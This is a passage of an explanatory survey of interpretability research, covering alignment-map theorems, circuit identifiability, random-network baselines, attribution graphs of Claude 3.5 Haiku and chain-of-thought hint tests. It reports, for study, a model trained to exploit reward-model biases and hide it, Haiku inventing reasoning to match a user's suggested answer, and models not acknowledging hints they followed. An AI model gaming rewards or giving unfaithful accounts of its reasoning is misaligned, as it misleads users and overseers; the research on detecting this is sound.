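Researchers also disagree about how many neurons a model needs at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In the parts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that they tested, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the error within the same increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%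 in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation that mentions every active neuron would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

A neuron in a feedforward block adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so each neuron already has a direction there. Neurons and directions are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests. It is harder to determine whether a variable in an algorithm corresponds to one neuron or to a pattern across many, because a neuron with one clear function may still encode only part of a variable. In the pairs network, h₁ detects that x₁ is larger than x₂, but representing "the first pair differs" also requires h₂.

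### When a subspace is an illusion

A rotation can also find a direction that controls the output without being the one the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching a subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions, can succeed by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". A layer with three units shows how:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

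The output comes entirely from h₃. Unit h₁ tracks x but has no effect on y, and h₂ could affect y but never varies. Now take the diagonal direction, z = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, and copy its value from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0. Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.5, so

y = 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1

This is what the output would be if x were 1, so the patch gets a perfect score. It works by combining information from a unit that doesn't affect the output with a connection the network never uses. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full would have left y at 0.

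Defenders of subspace methods can reply that the same description fits explanations that nobody would call illusions. Change the layer to

h₁ = x, h₂ = −x, h₃ = x, y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

Copying h₁ alone from the run with x = 1 again raises y from 0 to 1. The direction of h₁ is half the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The activations never vary along (1, 1), because h₁ + h₂ is always 0. They vary with x along (1, −1), but that variation has no effect on y. So this patch also combines a dormant direction with a disconnected one, and copying both units in full again leaves y at 0. Yet h₁ does carry x to the output, where h₂ happens to cancel it, much as some components in larger models oppose the main signal.

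This reply shows that a dormant direction alone does not discredit a result. It does not justify the result in the first example, where changing h₁ alone does nothing. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by testing the parts of a direction separately. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching either, and they discuss what further evidence would support it.

### Extensions in 2026

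Causal abstraction compares the results of whole runs, so an algorithm can match a network overall even if some of its steps have no counterpart of their own. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter version in which each equation of the algorithm must correspond to a particular part of the network that does the same job. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, to show that several earlier definitions, including constructive abstraction and the rotated kind, are special cases of one condition. It leaves open how often the stricter version holds in practice.

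In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without requiring anyone to state what the algorithm is. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If both networks use the same algorithm, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. A score of 1 means the two distances are indistinguishable, and 0 means a network's own variants are always closer.

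They first tried this on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the designs sort the numbers and two count them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs but 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

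If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, for example, appear to choose the name the same way. But making the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so someone has to find a circuit in the large model first.

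## When many explanations fit the same network

Philosophers were asking what it takes for a physical object to run a program long before anyone trained a large network. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam helped develop an early answer, that the object's states must map onto the program's states and follow one another in the order the program requires. In 1988, Putnam argued that this answer makes running a program trivial, because almost any object would then run almost any program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

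### Rocks that run programs

A rock warming in the sun can be described as running a program that switches back and forth between two states, A and B. If the rock's temperature over four seconds is 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees, we can define A as "20.1 or 20.3 degrees" and B as "20.2 or 20.4 degrees". The rock then goes through A, B, A and B, as the program requires. Other labels would fit it to any other four-step program that takes no input. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which he thought was running the word processor WordStar under some description. If the argument is right, saying that a brain runs a certain program explains nothing, since a wall runs it too.

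David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the translation has to preserve causal relations. The labels on the rock cover only what happened, whereas a program also determines what would have happened in other states. Most programs also have states with several parts. The algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects, for example, has one variable for each pair. Anything that runs it needs a separate part for each variable, and changing one part must have the effect the algorithm predicts, but the rock has no such parts.

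Causal abstraction is a precise version of Chalmers's idea. Geiger and colleagues point out that a theorem about neural networks raises the problem again in a stronger form, though many philosophers assumed that causal requirements of this kind had solved it.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

The theorem concerns alignment maps, which translate a layer's activations into the variables of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues allow the map to be any invertible function and make five assumptions:

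1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, for every possible answer, some activations lead to that answer.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
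5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, some map makes the network pass every interchange intervention test for the algorithm, whatever the algorithm is.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. This assumption looks the most doubtful because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, which can destroy information. But when they ran 1.28 million inputs through the small ReLU networks they had trained, they found no two inputs with the same activations.

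A network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, illustrates how the proof works. Its two hidden units copy the inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and it outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The algorithm first computes M, which is 0 if the inputs match and 1 if they differ, and then outputs yes if M = 0 and x₁ = 1. It always gives the same output as the network, although the network adds its inputs and never compares them.

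The map translates the two activations into two code numbers:

| Activations (h₁, h₂) | Codes | M |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 |

The first code stands for M, with 1 and 4 meaning 0, and 2 and 3 meaning 1. The second code is the spare, and it still identifies the input. Copying M from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) changes the codes to (1, 3). The algorithm then predicts yes, because M is now 0 and x₁ is still 1. No input produces the codes (1, 3), so the map's designer can choose which activations to translate them back into, and picks h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 5. The network adds these to get 10 and outputs yes.

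There are 12 mixed combinations like this one. The algorithm predicts yes for three of them and no for nine. The designer gives each one its own activations that lead to the predicted answer, so the score is 100%. The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs, and there are always enough activations because there are uncountably many real numbers.

The map does all the computation about M. It computes the algorithm's answer and supplies the network with activations that produce that answer. The network only turns some activations into a yes and others into a no.

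### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps by gradient descent, using invertible neural networks for the nonlinear ones.

They first tested a network with three layers of 16 units on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, the match with the natural algorithm got much worse by the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had reported. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. So the finding that the two relations are present in the first layer and gone by the third holds only if networks store such variables linearly.

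They then tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex maps still reached more than 80% intervention accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. It also matched the algorithm, less exactly, to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learn the task.

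These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. When a model that cannot choose the right name scores 100%, the ability to choose it must come from the map.

Other results suggest that the method still measures something. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. A linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. Simpler nonlinear maps also needed a trained model to score well. This makes sense if training leads the network to compute more of the task itself, so that the map has less to add. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may add something too.

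For the rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, the score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. According to the theorem, a perfect map should exist. But when a nonlinear map was trained on 1.28 million examples, it did not get above 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored above 99% on them, presumably by memorising them. Sutter and colleagues concluded that the map was too small for the complicated function in the proof.

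The network's activations suggest why this function is hard to learn. Among the raw inputs, the closest two with different relations were about twice as far apart as the closest two with the same relations. This ratio rose to about 20 in the first layer and about 45 in the third. The network placed inputs with the same relations close together, so their other differences, including the identity of the first object, remained but were tiny. A failed search can therefore be informative about a network even when a perfect map exists in theory.

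### Several circuits for one small network

A circuit needs no alignment map, but the same problem arises. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two short formulas do this:

- (x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)
- (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)

They are different algorithms, because the first computes whether both inputs are 1 and the second never does. Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. They tested only two of these against the network's activations and found 159 perfect mappings with nothing superfluous, including some for each formula.

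They also listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one alone, with everything outside it removed. Again, more than one worked perfectly. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal.

In statistical terms, the network's algorithm is not *identifiable* from these tests. A question is identifiable if the available evidence supports only one answer. Answers that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and more evidence of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can by using a magnet.

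Identifiability therefore depends on the evidence as well as the network. Normal runs of the example network cannot rule out unit b as the source of the output, but setting b to 0 can.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a definition. Choose a set of questions about the network, a set of candidate explanations, and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. The error of an explanation e is

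L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) over the questions q

The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, that both copy an input X, and its output is 1 if either unit is 1. The four possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. If circuits are judged only by their output when everything outside them is set to 0, the first three match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest of these three leaves A alone and B alone. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

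Suppose we intervene again, setting A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains.

When some explanation is perfect, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Researchers can therefore make progress by intervening in more ways, but in a large network they don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until they find those interventions, they can honestly report that either pathway in this network suffices, but not that A is the circuit.

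Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit on finding concepts. If topic changes whenever sentiment does in a data set, a method trained on it may recover a variable that mixes the two. More data of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other.

### Dead salmon and random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches.

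A network with random weights can play the part of the salmon. If an analysis finds an explanation there, the explanation cannot reflect anything the network has learned. The paper makes this into a statistical test. Run the same analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the test need not require much computation.

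The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each:

| Property | Model | Layers that beat the baseline of guessing | Layers that beat the random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all | none |
| Parts of speech | BERT | more than the middle ones | only the middle ones |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | all, including the initial word vectors | the last ones |

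The comparison measures what training added. BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite the result for film reviews, since random layers also pass on information about the words.

For locations, the random copies kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the later layers. The vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in where places are. By the last layer, this had fallen to about 38% in the random copies but was well above that in the trained model. So the model seems to build some of its map of the world, though far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

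Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Researchers often score a feature by asking a language model to describe it, then measuring how well the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues as evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure. In that study, autoencoders found interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights. For example, a feature might be accurately described as active only for the word "river" even though the network had learned nothing about rivers.

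A comparison with random networks would have revealed the perfect scores for untrained Pythia models, but it can only rule out explanations. If two algorithms fit the trained network and neither fits the random copies, the comparison does not show which is correct.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the construction in the proof. In the four-input example, the activations are the corners of a square, while the codes that replace them lie on a line from (1, 1) to (4, 4). No rotation can move the corners of a square onto one line.

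Another reason to prefer linear maps doesn't depend on the theorem. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can isolate. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, the next layer may not be able to use it.

Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which could be wrong in particular cases. Researchers have found numbers arranged on a helix in language models, and days of the week on a circle. (The circle may still fit the assumption, because a linear map can pick out the plane it lies in.) A researcher who has allowed only linear maps can't use a good match as evidence that the assumption is true. Sutter and colleagues thought the assumption was more likely because linear scores followed the model's accuracy, but they admitted they could not justify this inference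 formally.

The choice of map can decide which algorithm wins. In another of their tasks, the network receives three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R say whether the first, second and third pairs match. The network should answer yes if

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which is logically the same as

Q and (P or R)

These formulas suggest two algorithms with different intermediate variables. With linear maps, the second fitted the later layers better, while the first dropped to around 50%. With nonlinear maps, both fitted almost perfectly in the main comparison. These results therefore give a researcher reason to prefer the second algorithm only if they trust linear maps.

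### Preferring simpler explanations

One could instead allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set the penalty. They compare the problem to the earlier dispute about probes, in which researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

Simplicity also conflicts with accuracy when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, while the natural algorithm fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues point out that the natural algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network *misrepresents* that pair, which helps explain why its answer is wrong. If we always chose the algorithm with the best fit, we could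 never describe anything inside a network as an error.

This is a reason not to demand a perfect score, but it doesn't settle how much misfit to accept. An algorithm with ten exceptions is probably the wrong algorithm, but no one has shown where to draw the line between one and ten.

Sun and Toneva's method avoids choosing an algorithm, and they also used it to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names a word's part of speech. On their scale from 0 to 1, the similarity across all tokens was 0.48. Articles and prepositions did not differ from this average, but predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation was clearly more similar to the part-of-speech task, as one would expect if predicting them depends mainly on grammar. A narrow question such as how similar two tasks are may have an identifiable answer even when "What is the algorithm?" does not, though one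 cannot tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is much of a problem. On an interventionist view, even a strange map provides real control. Anyone who has the map for the four-input network can set M to 0 and get the answer the algorithm predicts. They are therefore inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm, and to accept that implementation is easy to achieve.

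They think a good explanation is harder to find. Such a map would probably be enough if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one time. But we almost always want to use a small sample of a network's behaviour to predict what it will do in other cases, or after further training. Most tasks also have no complete list of cases.

Their example is a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, she was using a narrower method. The map for the four-input network fails the same test because it is a table with four entries. If the network received the input (2, 2), the table would not show whether M was 0 or 1.

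Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. They repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names in the test data. They could then no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

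This is good evidence that prediction can distinguish a real match from an artificial one. It also shows that the new inputs have to differ in the right way, since new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. The test did not favour linear maps over nonlinear ones, so researchers can use complex maps and check them with it rather than take them on trust.

Researchers can also use a variable they have found to predict how a model will behave. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger and colleagues, located variables with linear maps and used them to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used. In a simpler test of the same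 sort, Wang and colleagues used the circuit for choosing names to predict correctly that the model would make more errors after an extra mention of "Mary".

We also have reason to expect a connection between algorithms and generalisation, because a network that has only memorised its training examples has no method to apply to new ones. Geiger and colleagues describe suggestive evidence that networks start to generalise at about the time an algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers.

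However, new inputs cannot always show which explanation is right. The two formulas for XOR agree on every input, so no ordinary run can distinguish them. They differ only in what happens when someone changes an intermediate variable. A demanding test would therefore fix the map in advance and use it to predict the results of interventions on new inputs. The experiment with new names did this for one algorithm, but did not compare it with rivals.

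If two explanations passed every such test, a pragmatist would say that nothing remained to be found out, since both would allow the same predictions and the same control. A realist, who thinks that a network runs one particular algorithm, would say that at least one of them was wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist's side but notes that its argument does not depend on this. A realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and so has just as much reason to ask whether the question is identifiable.

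## Causal explanations of large language models

Most of the networks behind these disputes were small or did one narrow task, but people mainly want explanations of what large commercial models do with ordinary requests. In March 2025 Anthropic published diagrams, which it called attribution graphs, of how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. Each graph explains a single word, or part of a word, in a single answer, so it is a claim of token causation.

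### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by replacing the model's feedforward blocks, whose neurons they considered too hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a short list of features, but they don't show how a block turns its input into its output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, which reads a block's input and imitates its output. In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. For the third layer, with x₃ as the residual stream, the features and the imitated output are

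a₃ = JumpReLU(W₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = V₁₃a₁ + V₂₃a₂ + V₃₃a₃

JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a threshold and zero otherwise. V₁₃ carries features from layer 1 to layer 3, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. Training brings ŷ close to the real output and penalises active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

Swapping the transcoder in for the feedforward blocks gives a *replacement model*. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. (These used only texts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.)

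The stand-in's output differs from the original model's half the time, and in those cases it can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made two corrections for each prompt. They added error terms equal to the difference between each original block's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They also copied the attention weights and the residual stream's rescaling factors from the original run and held them fixed. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt.

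Holding these numbers fixed also simplifies the arithmetic. The direct effect of one feature on another is

activation of the first × weight from the first to the second

and the effects that reach a feature add up to the number that goes into its JumpReLU. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so if nothing else feeds the "say Austin" feature, its input is 5.

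The graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each direct effect. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

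The steps so far do not intervene on the original model. The corrected replacement could reach the same activations by a different mechanism, so its graph is only a hypothesis about the original. The last step is to change the features' contributions inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the arrows predict.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, by way of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both kinds of route:

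- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku continued with words that were not capitals.

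They also took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result would not be expected if Haiku were only recalling a memorised sentence about Dallas. The swap shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but not how much the shortcut contributes to the normal answer. Swapping in places that were not American states sometimes required much stronger activations, which makes those results less representative of the model's normal behaviour.

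Other graphs revealed steps that are harder to guess. Although Haiku writes one word at a time, it can represent possible rhymes for the end of a line before it starts the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", for example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

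They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. It tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting biases described in its training data. Training had also discouraged it from mentioning this. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 test dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 texts when the dialogue format was removed. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

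### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from that quarter and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms contain some of what the graphs leave unexplained. The transcoder for Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the remainder came from error terms. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit, was 80%. Error terms have no arrows leading into them, and nobody can interpret them. For one request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly every node on the prompt was an error term, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

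Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the attention heads picked out that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model picked the right year.

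By default, the graphs also show only active features, which is a problem in cases of preemption. If we treat the units of the example network as features and set x to 1, the graph runs from x to a to d to y. It rightly leaves out b, but it also leaves out the backup c, whose activation is 0, and so wrongly implies that removing a would reduce the output to 0.

Inactive features matter in Haiku too. Features for familiar names suppress other features that make Haiku say it can't answer, and when this happens by mistake, Haiku may invent an answer. Explaining the invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", so they already had some idea of what to look for.

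Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions by intervening in the 18-layer model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. One layer after an intervention, the corrected replacement and the original changed in similar directions. The differences grew over more layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong.

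Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic, because holding a range of layers at their altered values forces direct effects within that range to match the graph. Researchers also usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. For reasons like these, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, like the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

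### Newer graphs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for models whose weights anyone can download. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes the software, which its developers tried on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

*ADAG* (2026) follows Arora and colleagues in using the model's own neurons instead of transcoders. It runs the model unchanged and simplifies only the backward calculation that assigns effects to neurons, so its graphs need no error terms. Programs then group the neurons and describe each group in words, which people had done by hand for Haiku. The effects are still estimates from a simplified calculation and need the same test by intervention.

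Other work also uses transcoders but studies a wider range of behaviour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images as well as text, though experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to study the kind of planning found in Haiku's poems, and reports that this planning emerges as models get larger. Both hold the attention weights fixed, so, like the original method, they don't explain how the model computes those weights.

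### Asking the model

It would be easier to ask a model why it gave an answer, and Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku about 36 + 59. According to the graph, Haiku adds by two routes at once. One gives an estimate near 92, and the other gives a last digit of 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, which together produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed to 98, but the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact.

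When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The model had used the last digits, as this explanation implied, but the graph showed an estimate of the sum's size instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

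Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike a report written afterwards, this text can be a cause of the answer, because the model uses it as input while writing the rest. The text can still be wrong about where its steps came from. In one test, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

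In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved Haiku away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion, the written reasoning ended at the new number. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

### The hint test

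Changing the user's suggestion requires no access to a model's internals, so anyone can run such a test on many models. In April 2025, Anthropic compared the procedure to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A.
3. If the answer changes to A, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

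Adding a hint to the prompt is an intervention on the input, and if the model's answer then changes, this is evidence that the hint made a difference. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, while DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Researchers repeated the test in 2026 on thirty models. All of them still sometimes followed wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The newest OpenAI models tested, the GPT-5.6 family, followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them. Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points.

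Part of that difference came from the design of the test. A correct hint counts only on questions that the model first got wrong, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second try. If a model answers a question correctly in 4 tries out of 10, then 4 out of 10 changes to the correct answer would have happened without the hint. Reasoning that leaves out the hint would be accurate in those cases. When the researchers dropped the questions that a model had sometimes answered correctly without the hint, about 41% of the total, the median difference fell to 19 points.

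The scores also depend on which model judges the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus found less acknowledgement of hints in R1's reasoning than Claude Opus 4.8 found in the same texts, and nobody had correct labels to check which was right. Many recent models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of older models.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, and found that the "thinking" text written before the answer and the visible answer itself differed in how faithfully they reflected the hint. A test that checks only the answer may therefore miss an acknowledgement of the hint in the thinking text.

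A model's written reasoning may have led to its answer even if it never mentions a hint. The hint could have influenced individual steps, which then produced the conclusion, so the text would be an incomplete account of the causes rather than an invented one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues that most safety analyses may not need complete faithfulness. METR prefers to treat the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. This defence is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing things down. Models can usually answer the questions in hint tests without doing so, so the results may not apply to harder work.

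*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) combines the two approaches by building graphs for selected sentences of the reasoning and looking for mismatches between the graphs and the text. A mismatch could mean that the text is wrong, or it could come from something the graph leaves out.

### What the evidence for a claim supports

Researchers can also misstate causes. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's levels to set out which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. The first row below is their own example about sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). The other two rows apply their points about other behaviours to sentiment.

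| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy | A linear probe can read sentiment from layer 12 | The model represents or computes sentiment there |
| Overwriting an activation changes the model's verdicts on a set of reviews | Changing this activation changes verdicts under the tested conditions | This is *the* sentiment mechanism, or the effect will hold for other texts |
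| For one review that the model called negative, a different activation would have made the verdict positive | This verdict depended on this activation | The same is true of other reviews |

Joshi and colleagues consider the last kind of evidence rare, because ordinary patching does not specify what else about the case stays fixed. This standard seems too strict for claims about activations. As Asiaee points out, a network has no further randomness once the input and the intervention are fixed. Rerunning the same review with one activation changed therefore shows what the network would have output for that review if the activation had been different. It is harder to know what would have happened if the model had represented the review as positive, since the activation may carry information besides sentiment.

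Joshi and colleagues then compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They put probes on the first level and patching on the second. They counted verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", and phrases such as "the circuit", as claims on the third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (uncertainty range 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one level too high, typically because they described patching results as the mechanism, while 12.4% of all scored claims were two levels too high. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space was probably not the reason.

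The figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary words. For example, "the circuit" may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. Reclassifying 12 claims that relied only on such conventions lowers the rate to 47%. The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". It placed "X encodes Y" on the third level, although the paper's own checklist for researchers places it on the first.

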